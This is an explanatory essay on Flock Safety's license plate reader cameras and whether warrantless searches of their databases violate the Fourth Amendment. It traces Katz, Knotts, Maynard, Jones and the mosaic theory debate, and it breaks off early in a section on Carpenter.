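# Warrantless Flock camera searches and the Fourth Amendment

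## What do Flock cameras record, and when do police need a warrant?

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, sells roadside cameras to police departments, businesses and neighborhood associations across the United States. The cameras are automated license plate readers (ALPRs). They photograph passing vehicles, software reads the plates, and a database stores each sighting with its time and place. An officer can later type in a plate and see where that car has been, usually without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits police searches, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether looking up a car's past in a plate-reader database counts as a search. Lower courts have mostly said it does not. In October 2026 a judge in Oklahoma disagreed and threw out the results of a warrantless Flock search.

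*What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, traces license plate readers to Britain in the mid-1970s, where police wanted them for terrorism investigations. Flock started in 2017 and is now the leading vendor. Every U.S. police department serving more than a million residents uses plate readers, compared with about 22 percent of departments overall, according to federal statistics in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). Flock is at the center of the legal fight because its cameras feed a shared database that agencies can search "with a few keystrokes and without a warrant" (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

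### One car, from photograph to query

The most reliable public account of how Flock cameras work comes from *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), in which two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 cameras. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia based its description on facts that both sides largely accepted.

A Flock camera on a roadside pole in Norfolk photographs nearly every vehicle traveling past in one direction, day and night, whether or not anyone suspects the driver of anything. Some intersections have four cameras, one for each direction. Each camera takes roughly six to twelve still images per pass, according to the technology site ZDNET, as quoted by beSpacific.

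Software then turns the picture into text. Flock's chief executive writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) that the company trains its machine learning models on plate designs from all 50 states, retrains them weekly, and gives every reading a confidence score. The software also records the pickup's make, type and color, along with details such as its roof rack or a bumper sticker. Flock calls these details a "Vehicle Fingerprint." The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Innocence Project and Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, 2026), filed in support of the Norfolk drivers, lists other details it includes, such as broken taillights, custom rims and temporary or missing plates. An officer can therefore search for a vehicle without knowing its plate number.

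A Flock record does not include the driver's name. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), the company's statement of its legal position, relies heavily on this fact, noting that people lend, rent and share cars and that a photograph of a rear plate does not show who was driving. This is true of any single photograph, but it matters less in practice because an officer can use the plate number to find the registered owner, and most cars have one or two regular drivers.

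The image goes to encrypted servers with the date, time and camera location attached. This stored record of one vehicle passing one camera is a sighting. How long it is kept depends on the customer and on state law. For most of Flock's history the default was 30 days. On August 13, 2026, the company cut its recommended period to seven days, but Langley says in the announcement that existing customers will keep their current periods, so the change has little effect on older contracts unless a city adopts it. A Virginia law cut Norfolk's period from 30 days to 21 in July 2025. Retention periods don't apply to sightings an officer has already downloaded, and police can keep data longer as evidence in an investigation.

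The retention period sets how far back an officer can look. The district court found that Norfolk's cameras recorded the two plaintiffs' cars an average of two to three times a day. That works out to about 40 to 65 sightings of each car in the database at any time. Neither driver was a suspect, and Norfolk police never looked either of them up outside the lawsuit.

As the system files the pickup's sighting, it also compares the plate with a hot list, a list of vehicles that police want to find. Flock's hot list draws on the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and statewide databases, and officers can add custom lists. If the pickup is on a list, officers get an alert with the date, time and place. Langley says that the system checks the issuing state as well as the number, discards low-confidence readings, and relies on an officer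 to confirm the plate by eye before acting. He reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, but that figure counts only errors that someone noticed and reported, so the true rate could be higher. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law say that misread plates and officers who skipped the visual check have caused wrongful detentions.

If the pickup is on no list, nothing visible happens. The sighting sits in the database until it expires or somebody asks for it.

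Suppose that two weeks later a detective investigates a burglary near that intersection. After logging in with a username and password, the detective can search by full or partial plate, search by a description of the vehicle, or call up every photograph that a particular camera took during a given hour. A full-plate search returns what Flock, in marketing quoted in an older ACLU paper, calls "a detailed report of the suspect vehicle's history over a given timeframe." Depending on the agency's settings, the results may include sightings from other cities' cameras.

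The detective also has to give a reason for the search, and Flock has tightened this requirement several times. Officers used to type any reason they liked into a text field, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). Since December 2025 they have had to choose an offense type from a menu, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. By the end of 2026, Flock intends to require a case code for every police search. Officers could override the requirement in emergencies, but the system would flag each override for later review. According to a report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), this would be the first time Flock had required a case number from its roughly 7,000 law enforcement agencies.

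These controls are worthwhile and make it easier to catch an officer looking up an ex-partner, but they differ from a warrant. A case code ties a search to a file, but it does not show that anything in the file gives grounds to look up a particular car, and no one outside the police checks beforehand. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes this objection from Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm representing the Norfolk drivers. He said that "police officers are the ones deciding who and when to search" and that judges should decide instead.

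### Why an alert and a historical query raise different arguments

Police could have learned of the pickup's Tuesday drive through a hot-list alert or a historical query. An alert shows officers where a car is now, but only if someone has already listed the car. A historical query shows where a car was in the past, quite possibly on days when no one had any interest in it.

The alert automates what an officer on a street corner could do with a list of stolen plate numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) explains that courts generally do not treat "mere observation" of something in plain view as a search, and infers that the first reading of a plate is ordinarily not one either. The ACLU of Indiana contrasts Flock with a reader that photographs a plate, checks it against a local list and deletes the data if there is no match. Such a reader could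 still find stolen cars without keeping a record of where other people drove.

It's much harder to find a precedent in older police work for searching historical plate data. A detective in 1990 who became interested in a pickup on the 20th of the month could not go back and watch it on the 6th. The detective could only ask witnesses or hope that a parking attendant had written something down. A database that has already recorded everyone removes that limit, and civil liberties groups want judges to control this part of the system most. *Too Little, Too Late* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that police should, at a minimum, need a warrant to search historical plate data on specific vehicles.

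If officers keep one person's car on a custom hot list for a month, the alerts add up to much the same log as a historical search covering that month. The street-corner comparison doesn't fit that use well. But a typical alert, for a stolen car or a missing child, is the easiest use for police to defend, and a ruling on one kind of use doesn't automatically apply to the other.

A person can also challenge the collection of images on its own. In the Norfolk case, the district court split the system into "Step One," photographing cars and storing the images, and "Step Two," querying the database. It noted that hot lists work differently and had limited relevance to the suit. Drivers whom police have never looked up can challenge Step One, while criminal defendants usually challenge Step Two because the query produced the evidence.

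### How many cameras there are

The size of Flock's camera network matters legally as well as politically. Several judges who have ruled for the police have warned that a warrant could become necessary as the number of cameras grows. Published counts differ, and Flock does not release a list of its cameras.

In July 2026, The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target* reported Flock's statement that it had 90,000 to 100,000 cameras on public roadways and collected data on about 20 billion plates a month. By mid-August, Flock said it had more than 120,000 cameras, according to Watford (2026) of the news service Stateline. WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* (2026) gave a figure of more than 119,000.

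DeFlock The USA's *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) examines a file of Flock's device records that a security researcher, Joshua Michael, says he downloaded in December 2025. The file lists 123,638 plate-reading cameras in service. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras and has no motive to defend Flock's figure of 120,000, yet it concludes that the figure was about right. It also refutes a popular claim that the network is twice as large as Flock admits, because that claim counts cameras that were still in planning or had already been taken down. The network had therefore probably passed 120,000 before the lower figure appeared in July, so a month of building does not explain the jump. The lower figure may have been out of date, or it may have covered only cameras on public roads and not those on private property, but both explanations are guesses.

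Volunteers' maps give a rough check from outside the company:

- SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) found 133,607 plate readers of all brands on one such map in August, about 110,000 of them Flock's.
- Congressional Research Service figures for the end of August are a little higher, at more than 137,000 of all brands and over 80 percent Flock.
- DeFlock The USA counted 115,062 active Flock cameras on its own map in late September.
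- In November Seets used the crowdsourced OpenStreetMap and reported more than 100,000.

Volunteers miss some cameras, so their totals should be somewhat low, and they are below 120,000 by a plausible margin. About 120,000 is therefore the best estimate for late 2026, and DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) still used that figure on December 5. The real total may have risen or fallen since. More than 50 agencies or local governments canceled, suspended or rejected contracts or switched off their cameras in the first seven and a half months of the year, according to a tracker that Rankin and Lauer cite, but the December 2025 file also listed tens of thousands of devices awaiting installation.

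The figure of 20 billion a month is less precise. Flock advertised "more than twenty billion" in April, and Young Americans for Liberty, another group campaigning against the cameras, repeats that number alongside the 120,000 cameras that Flock reported in August. The total stayed the same while the reported number of cameras changed by a fifth or more, so it is a round number for publicity. If accurate, it works out to about 5,500 plate reads per camera per day. The total counts every read separately, so a commuter who passes four cameras each way adds eight reads every working day.

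A national total also reveals little about any one driver. What an officer can learn about the blue pickup depends on how many cameras are along the roads its owner uses and how long the agencies that run them keep the data.

### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The first half of the Fourth Amendment protects the right of the people "to be secure in their ..." The second half allows warrants only "upon probable cause," supported by an oath and "particularly describing the place to be searched" and the people or things to be seized.

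Under the Fourth Amendment, courts ask whether the government carried out a search or seizure and, if so, whether it was reasonable. If there was neither, the Congressional Research Service notes, the inquiry typically ends there, however weak the officer's reasons were. If there was a search and the officer had no warrant, courts presume that it was unreasonable unless it fits a recognized exception, such as an emergency or consent.

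"Search" therefore has a narrower meaning in Fourth Amendment law than in ordinary use. An officer who types a plate number into a search box may not be conducting a search in the constitutional sense.

Courts use two tests to decide whether police have conducted a Fourth Amendment search. Under the property test, officers search when they physically intrude on a person, house, paper or effect to get information, as they did when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car in *United States v. Jones* (2012). A camera on a pole doesn't physically intrude on the cars it photographs, so disputes over plate readers mainly involve the other test.

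That test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded a man's side of his calls about illegal bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. In a separate opinion, Justice John Marshall Harlan set out the two requirements that courts have used ever since. The person must actually have expected privacy, and that expectation must be one "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'" An expectation that meets both requirements is a reasonable expectation of privacy, and a government act that intrudes on it is a search.

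Litigation nearly always centers on the second part of the test, which two careful judges can answer differently on the same facts. Judges don't poll the public. They look to earlier cases and to what people at the founding would have considered an unreasonable intrusion, and then they make a judgment. The district court in the Norfolk case acknowledged this, citing a leading treatise that treats the test as a value judgment. In wording the treatise borrows from the law professor Anthony Amsterdam, the question is whether, if this kind of surveillance went unregulated, the privacy and freedom left to citizens would shrink to a degree "inconsistent with the aims of a free and open society."

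The Court also said in *Katz* that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public," the sentence that has helped the police most in plate-reader cases. License plates are plainly exposed, since the law requires drivers to display them. It is harder to say whether a month of a car's movements is exposed in the same way.

If a court finds that a Flock query is a search, police usually need a warrant to make it lawful. A warrant is an order from a judge or magistrate who has no part in the investigation. To get one, an officer must swear to facts that establish probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. This takes more than a hunch but much less than proof. A detective could probably meet the standard with a witness who saw a blue pickup leave a burglary and remembered most of the plate, but not with mere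 curiosity about the pickup's owner. The warrant must also have particularity, which means it must state where officers may look and what they may look for, so that they cannot use it to search more broadly. A warrant for a historical query might be limited to one plate over certain dates.

When police carry out an unlawful search, the main remedy in a criminal case is suppression. If the judge grants the defendant's request to suppress the evidence, prosecutors cannot use it to prove guilt at trial. Suppression can also cover evidence that the search led to. If a historical query led officers to stop the pickup, and the stop led to a stolen laptop under the seat, the defendant will try to have the laptop excluded too. Prosecutors may still win with other evidence, and under the good-faith exception a court may admit illegally obtained evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant or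 on binding law. Drivers who haven't been charged, like the two in Norfolk, have no evidence to suppress, so they sue for a court order against the program.

Most plate-reader cases therefore depend on whether the query was a search. Officers seldom have a warrant when they run a historical query, so if a judge calls it a search, it is presumed unreasonable, and the government has to find an exception or fall back on good faith. If the judge finds that there was no search, the government wins without having to justify the query. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of September 2026, no federal law dealt specifically with police use of plate readers, and state laws varied. In a state without its own rules, only the Fourth Amendment or the department's own policy protects the driver of the pickup from a groundless query.

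Flock Safety argues that its cameras only take still pictures of vehicles in public view, each at a single time and place, and that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy in license plates, which the government issues to be seen. The challengers reply in the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026) that photographing every driver around the clock and keeping the results amounts to monitoring people's daily movements, and that the government needs a warrant based on probable cause to do so.

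## When does watching a car in public become a search?

An officer who follows a pickup through town is not conducting a search, because anyone on the sidewalk could see the same thing. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied that reasoning to electronic tracking, and lawyers in plate-reader cases still argue about how broadly the ruling applies.

### The beeper and the open road

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) began when the chemical manufacturer 3M told Minnesota narcotics officers that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals useful for making drugs. Officers found that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon container of chloroform and waited for him to buy it.

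The officers followed the chloroform by sight and by radio signal, first to the house of an accomplice named Petschen and then in Petschen's car toward Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers broke off the chase and lost the signal at about the same time. About an hour later, a helicopter crew picked it up again at a cabin near Shell Lake that belonged to a third man, Knotts. After watching the cabin on and off for three days, the officers got a search warrant and found a drug laboratory inside.

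Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the Court that a person driving on public roads has "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one ..." Petschen had "voluntarily conveyed to anyone who wanted to look" which roads he took, where he stopped and where he ended up. The beeper only helped the officers notice what was already in view. The officers had lost sight of the car, but that didn't matter to Rehnquist because a police car following at a distance could have seen it arrive.

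Knotts's lawyer had warned that a ruling for the government would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that the "reality hardly suggests abuse." He added that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, the Court could decide then "whether different constitutional principles may be applicable." He also stressed the officers' limited use of the beeper, since nothing in the record showed that they had relied on it after the drum came to rest.

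The Court limited the use of beepers the following year in *United States v. Karo* (1984). According to the case syllabus, a government informant told a federal drug agent that Karo and two other men were ordering 50 gallons of ether to extract cocaine from imported clothing. Agents swapped in a can with a beeper inside. The Court held that planting the beeper was not a search, because the can did not yet belong to Karo. But police needed a warrant to use the beeper to learn what was inside a home, which nobody could have seen from the street. They could still track a beeper on the highway without one.

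*Karo* offers little direct support for a challenge to plate readers, because a camera aimed at a public road doesn't reveal the inside of anyone's house. Drivers must instead argue that their movements in public can become private when the police collect enough records of them.

### Twenty-eight days in a Jeep

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that argument in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in the city, Lawrence Maynard managed it, and a task force suspected both of trafficking cocaine. Agents got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on Jones's Jeep within ten days and inside the District of Columbia. They attached it on the eleventh day, in Maryland, and tracked the Jeep for 28 days. The government conceded that it had violated the warrant but argued that it had never needed one.

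Prosecutors argued that *Knotts* had already settled the question. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the panel, read *Knotts* as a ruling about a single trip of roughly 100 miles. He noted that the brief that prompted Rehnquist's "dragnet" remark had warned of 24-hour surveillance of any citizen, and he concluded that the Court had not decided whether prolonged tracking of one person was a search.

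Three other federal appeals courts had thought the open question was about mass surveillance of many people at once. Plate readers arguably fit both readings, since they record nearly everyone who passes and keep weeks of data on each car. But the Seventh Circuit, one of those three courts, may not side with drivers. According to the D.C. Circuit, it had assumed in passing that tracking a car with cameras on lampposts would not be a search.

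Ginsburg then asked whether Jones had exposed a month of his movements to the public. Officers could lawfully have followed him every day, but as Ginsburg read the Supreme Court's cases, the answer depended on what people can expect others actually to do. A bus passenger expects strangers to handle a bag in the overhead rack but not to feel it for its contents, and in *Bond v. United States* (2000) the Court held that a border agent who squeezed a passenger's bag had violated the Fourth Amendment. Likewise, a stranger might see Jones on any one trip, but Ginsburg called the chance that a stranger would see a whole month of trips "essentially nil."

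Jones might still have exposed the whole of his movements by exposing each part. Ginsburg answered with a case about rap sheets, the FBI's summaries of people's criminal records. The Supreme Court had let the FBI withhold them from journalists even though each conviction was already public somewhere, because the compilation affected privacy in a way that the scattered courthouse files did not. Long surveillance, Ginsburg wrote, similarly reveals "what a person does repeatedly, what he does not do," and the order in which he does things. One visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby supply store a few weeks later changes the visit's meaning. The prosecutors had used Jones's data this way, telling the jury in their opening statement to watch for the pattern.

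This is the mosaic theory, the view that observations that are not searches individually can amount to a search when combined. Government lawyers had long used the phrase in national security cases to argue that harmless-looking facts could reveal a secret to someone who had enough of them. Law professor Orin Kerr applied the label to the Fourth Amendment on the day of the decision, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment* (2010), and called the ruling potentially revolutionary.

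Ginsburg declined to say whether a month of in-person surveillance would also be a search. He wrote that it hardly ever happens because it costs too much, whereas an extra day of GPS tracking costs almost nothing. To match the GPS tracker with photography, he wrote, police would need "a net of video cameras so dense and so widespread" that it caught every movement, along with people to piece the pictures together.

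Flock's software now pieces together sightings of a car, but its cameras still record far less than the surveillance Ginsburg imagined would. Norfolk's cameras recorded each plaintiff's car two or three times a day, while the tracker on Jones's Jeep reported every seven seconds when the Jeep was moving. A judge who accepts *Maynard* still has to decide how much a partial record reveals.

### Five votes, two theories

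The Supreme Court reviewed the decision as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the government had conducted a search but disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on property. A car is an "effect" under the Fourth Amendment, and agents had physically occupied Jones's Jeep to get information. That was enough to decide the case, so Scalia did not rule on whether Jones could expect privacy in his movements.

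Scalia wrote that, under the Court's precedents, officers could probably lawfully follow a man by eye for four weeks, even with a large team. Getting the same result electronically and without a trespass might be "an unconstitutional invasion of privacy," but he saw no reason to decide that yet. His property-based reasoning doesn't help drivers challenge a camera on a pole, so they rely on the two concurring opinions instead.

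Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, thought Scalia had focused on a trivial detail, a small object attached to the bottom of a car, and ignored the tracking. If the government required carmakers to build a GPS device into every vehicle, police could track anyone for as long as they liked without a trespass, and Scalia's rule would not apply.

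Alito's reasoning depended on how long the tracking lasted and what such surveillance used to cost. Before computers, four weeks of constant tracking would have required "a large team of agents, multiple vehicles, and perhaps aerial assistance." Police would have spent that much only on an exceptional case, so people could assume that nobody was recording their every drive. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets, but he considered "longer term GPS monitoring in investigations of most offenses" a search. He did not say exactly when tracking becomes a search, only that "the line was surely crossed before the 4-week mark."

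Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but also agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, which gave that view five votes. In her own concurrence, she wrote that even short-term GPS monitoring deserved particular attention because it can show a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a defense lawyer, a mosque or a gay bar. The government can keep such records and search them years later. Because the tracking is cheap and secret, it also escapes the usual restraints on police abuse, which she described, quoting an earlier case, as "limited police resources and community hostility."

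She would ask whether people reasonably expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits "more or less at will." She would also consider whether the police should have such a tool without oversight from another branch of government.

The two approaches could produce different results for a plate query. Alito's would most help a driver whose query returned a long history that would have been too expensive for police to gather by hand. It would do little for a driver whose query covered a single weekend. Sotomayor's might protect that driver too if the car was seen at a clinic, but she would probably also consider how complete the record was, since she was describing "a precise, comprehensive record of a person's public movements."

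In United States v. Jones, Justice Sotomayor was nearly alone in her concern about short-term tracking. According to SCOTUSblog's reading of the opinions, Justice Scalia and three of the justices who joined him strongly suggested that short-term monitoring is not a search. With Justice Alito's group, that makes eight justices who leaned toward leaving it unregulated where police had not trespassed.

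The five votes on long-term tracking did not create a binding rule, because the majority opinion decided the case on other grounds. Police still took them seriously. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) reports that soon after the decision, the FBI's general counsel told a law school audience that the concurrences were causing turmoil inside the bureau.

### Twelve sightings of one pickup

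GPS tracking produced more than 2,000 pages of data about Jones, but a far smaller record can illustrate the same point. The invented sightings below are of the blue pickup, whose registration lists its owner's home address across town from all three cameras.

| Week | Day and time | Where the camera is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday, 7:52 a.m. | Access road to a cancer center, inbound |
| 1 | Tuesday, 12:21 p.m. | Access road to a cancer center, outbound |
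| 1 | Wednesday, 9:41 p.m. | Elm Street, inbound |
| 1 | Thursday, 6:34 a.m. | Elm Street, outbound |
| 1 | Friday, 12:47 p.m. | Street beside a mosque |
| 2 | Tuesday, 7:49 a.m. | Access road to a cancer center, inbound |
| 2 | Wednesday, 9:55 p.m. | Elm Street, inbound |
| 2 | Thursday, 6:31 a.m. | Elm Street, outbound |
| 2 | Friday, 12:44 p.m. | Street beside a mosque |
| 3 | Tuesday, 7:55 a.m. | Access road to a cancer center, inbound |
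| 3 | Wednesday, 9:38 p.m. | Elm Street, inbound |
| 3 | Friday, 12:49 p.m. | Street beside a mosque |

Each of these sightings reveals little on its own. A truck on the access road at eight in the morning could be delivering linen, and plenty of people drive down Elm Street at night. Together, the sightings suggest the owner is having weekly cancer treatment, attends Friday prayers and spends Wednesday nights with somebody on Elm Street. A neighbor might know one of these things, but it is hard to imagine a stranger knowing all of them. A detective could learn them all in one sitting without ever having seen the truck.

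The detective could also be wrong. The owner may be driving a parent to treatment, or may have lent the truck to a nephew who works night shifts. Flock's objection that a plate does not identify the driver has some merit here. But a false conclusion about someone's illness or marriage can also do harm, and the pattern still gives an officer places to visit and people to question.

Without those few cameras, the same 18 days of driving might show only a commute. What a plate history reveals depends heavily on where the cameras are, and neither the driver nor the officer can tell in advance what a query will show. That makes it hard to write a rule based on the number of days alone.

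### Kerr's objections, applied to a plate query

Kerr thinks courts should reject the mosaic theory. He points out that Fourth Amendment law has traditionally evaluated each step of police work separately. If an officer moves a stereo to see its serial number and then writes the number down, a court asks whether moving the stereo was a search, and then whether writing down the number was. If no single step is a search, the steps together aren't one either. Under that approach, a court would treat the pickup's log as twelve separate glances at a license plate. Putting small facts together used to be "good police work rather than cause for alarm," and it is how officers build the probable cause they need for a warrant.

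Kerr's main objection is practical. Courts that adopt the theory must say how much surveillance is too much, and he doubts that they can. If they decide that 28 days is too long, they must still decide whether 14 is. They must also decide how to measure surveillance. Kerr imagines a GPS device that switches on for one hour a day for four weeks, which could count as 28 days of surveillance or 28 hours. If the device records a position only once a month, that could count as a month of surveillance or a single observation. He adds that a week of tracking reveals very little about a suspect who rarely drives and a great deal about one who drives for hours every day.

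These examples may have looked contrived in 2012, but a plate reader closely resembles Kerr's intermittent GPS device. It records a car for an instant each time the car passes a camera. A GPS tracker reports almost continuously, so the number of days it runs is a fair measure of how much it reveals. That measure works much less well for the pickup, which was recorded twelve times in 18 days.

Defenders of the mosaic theory can reply that some cases are clear even if the boundary between them isn't. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson 2020) gives the example that police might need a warrant to track a car for three months but would not need one to track it for three minutes. Defenders can also point out that judges regularly apply vague standards, as a group of privacy scholars including Christopher Slobogin and Danielle Citron argued to the Supreme Court in *Jones*.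 Another group of supporters wrote that settling such puzzles "is why we have judges." Kerr found neither argument persuasive. He wrote that if experts who like the theory can't say how it works, their confidence in judges is no substitute for an answer.

Some defenders have tried to supply one. Slobogin drafted a model statute whose requirements vary with the kind and length of surveillance, using thresholds such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Clear numbers would help an officer running a camera search. But a legislature can simply choose 48 hours, while a judge has to explain why the Constitution requires that limit rather than 50. Kerr notes that even Slobogin offered his scheme as legislation, not as a reading of the Fourth Amendment.

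A group that included three Columbia University computer scientists tried to use machine learning to find out whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and at what point a mosaic forms, as Steven Bellovin (2014) describes in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*. Their paper, *When Enough is Enough*, starts from the observation that combining innocuous data reveals more than each piece does alone. Researchers can test this by measuring, for example, how many sightings a program needs before it predicts where the pickup will be next Wednesday. How accurate a prediction has to be before it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy is a value judgment that they can't settle by measurement.

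In *A Shattered Looking Glass*, David Gray and Danielle Citron explain the theory as a claim that people can reasonably expect privacy in certain quantities of information, even when they have no such expectation in the parts. This version suits plate readers better than a count of days. For a plate query, the quantity might be the number of sightings, the number of places or the share of a person's driving that the log captures. Judges have since begun counting sightings, but they still have no threshold. The Supreme Court has not set one for cars, although it held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that getting seven days of phone location records was a search. Kerr's objection about length still applies, and it is stronger against plate readers than against the GPS tracker he had in mind.

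Kerr's next objection is less damaging. Investigators tracked Jones using a GPS device, phone records, a camera outside his club and officers on the street. Kerr asks which of these methods count toward a mosaic, and he mentions license plate cameras as another candidate. He also asks whether anyone would cross a seven-day limit if state police tracked a man for five days and federal agents tracked him for another five.

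A historical query mostly avoids this problem because it is one request to one database, with a start date and an end date, and the system can record what the officer received. The problem returns if a detective requests one week of data on Monday and another week on Tuesday, or if two departments each run a short query and share the results. Courts would need a rule against splitting up a long query to get around the limit. That seems manageable, and much easier than adding together a month of work by several teams.

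Kerr also asks which act is the search. Traditionally, the Fourth Amendment covers how the police get information, not what they do with it afterward. But Alito wrote of monitoring and cataloging movements, and Sotomayor of recording and aggregating them. If the search depends on cataloging, Kerr asks, has a mosaic formed when data sits unanalyzed in a computer? Does one form if a private company gathers the data and the police only study it?

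For plate readers, the answer depends on whether the driver challenges the cameras or the query. A query is easy to describe as getting information. The detective types in a plate without knowing where the car has been and gets back a list of its past locations, which nobody had compiled before. A judge can call the query the search without claiming that the Fourth Amendment governs thinking.

The argument is harder to make for drivers whom nobody has looked up. Kerr quotes the Court's statement in *Karo* that it had never treated "potential, as opposed to actual, invasions of privacy" as searches. An unread log of the pickup's trips seems much like a potential invasion. Drivers could answer that the invasion is actual because the government has already recorded and stored their movements, and Sotomayor worried about records that the government can mine years later. Still, the mosaic theory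 applies more easily to a completed query than to a camera program as a whole.

Kerr asks what the remedy should be if police track a car for ten days when the limit is seven. A court could exclude all ten days of data or only the last three. It would also have to decide whether to exclude evidence of a crime that officers saw on the second day, before any search had occurred. Kerr also describes a heroin case in which three men shared three cars, each with its own tracker that ran for a different length of time, which raises the question of which man could challenge which tracker.

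A historical query removes part of this puzzle. The officer gets every sighting at once, so no period of lawful watching precedes the search, and a court can treat the whole result as the product of one unlawful act. But if the sighting that mattered came from the afternoon of the burglary, prosecutors would have a good argument that a lawful one-day query would have found it anyway. Courts sometimes admit illegally obtained evidence when police would inevitably have discovered it lawfully. A mosaic rule makes that argument easier, because under it the short version of the same query is not a search. Shared cars also remain a problem.

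The first of Kerr's two broader criticisms is that Alito and Ginsburg relied on what people expect strangers or the police to do, and most people have no idea what the police do. Many get their ideas from television, so a popular crime drama about tireless detectives with advanced equipment could, in principle, shrink everyone's constitutional rights. Plate readers add another problem. As more people learn about the cameras, fewer can honestly say that a record of their driving would surprise them, so a surprise-based test could protect them less as surveillance spreads.

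This is a serious problem for Alito's version of the theory but a much smaller one for Sotomayor's, at least if she is asking how much power the police should have over people's private lives. But her test leaves more to the judge. Kerr complains that phrases like "more or less at will" are closer to suggestions for further inquiry than to legal standards, and he is right that an officer at a desk could not apply them.

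The other criticism is that constitutional rulings may discourage legislation. When the Supreme Court refused to protect bank records and the phone numbers people dial, Congress responded with privacy statutes. Kerr predicted that a vague promise of mosaic protection would make lawmakers feel less need to act, but the history of plate readers gives this prediction little support. Most courts have ruled that the Fourth Amendment does not cover these queries. By his reasoning, those rulings should have prompted legislation, yet Congress has not acted and only some states have. Drivers in the other states have neither constitutional nor statutory protection while they wait for lawmakers, and Kerr gives this problem too little weight.

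Kerr accepts that courts sometimes need to expand the Fourth Amendment when technology gives the police new powers. He wants each expansion to cover a whole type of surveillance, as in *Katz*, where the Supreme Court's rule for eavesdropping on a phone booth did not depend on how much the police listened. In his view, either *Knotts* still strikes the right balance or the Court should overrule it and treat tracking a car on public roads as a search from the first minute. Applied to plate readers, that rule would make every historical query a search, even one covering a single afternoon.

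That rule would be far easier to follow than the mosaic theory and would protect drivers more. It would also require a warrant to check whether a particular truck passed a particular corner at noon, which an officer standing there could have seen without one. The mosaic theory exists because many judges find that result too strict and unlimited tracking too permissive. In reply to Kerr, a writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that some shift toward the theory would be necessary to keep the Fourth Amendment's guarantees meaningful in practice, much as courts had to move beyond property rules once police could listen from a distance.

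In *Much Ado About Mosaics*, Smith (2013) argues that both camps overstated the role of aggregation in the *Jones* concurrences. Sotomayor's opinion supports this reading. Even brief tracking troubled her because it was secret, inexpensive and subject to no outside check, and a judge could give weight to those concerns without deciding how many sightings make a mosaic.

The judges who hear most plate-reader cases cannot adopt Kerr's cleaner alternative, because only the Supreme Court can overrule *Knotts*. A trial judge who thinks that three weeks of the pickup's movements differ from one drive to a cabin has to base that distinction on the question about dragnets that *Knotts* left open, the *Jones* concurrences, or the Court's later decisions.

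## What did Carpenter and Chatrie decide about location records?

The Supreme Court's two big decisions on tracking since *Jones* both concern phones. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the government conducted a search when it got seven days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company. In June 2026, the Court reached the same result in *Chatrie* for two hours of records from Google. Neither majority discussed license plate readers, but Flock and the lawyers suing over its cameras both now say *Chatrie* supports them.

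### A phone near four robberies

In 2011, police arrested four men suspected of robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit. One of them confessed that a changing crew had robbed nine stores in Michigan and Ohio over four months. He named 15 accomplices, including Timothy Carpenter, and gave the FBI Carpenter's phone number.

Prosecutors then wanted to know where Carpenter's phone had been. A phone connects to nearby antennas, called cell sites, and each connection leaves the phone company with a time-stamped record, called cell-site location information (CSLI). Because CSLI shows only which antenna a phone used, each record could place Carpenter only within a wedge-shaped area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

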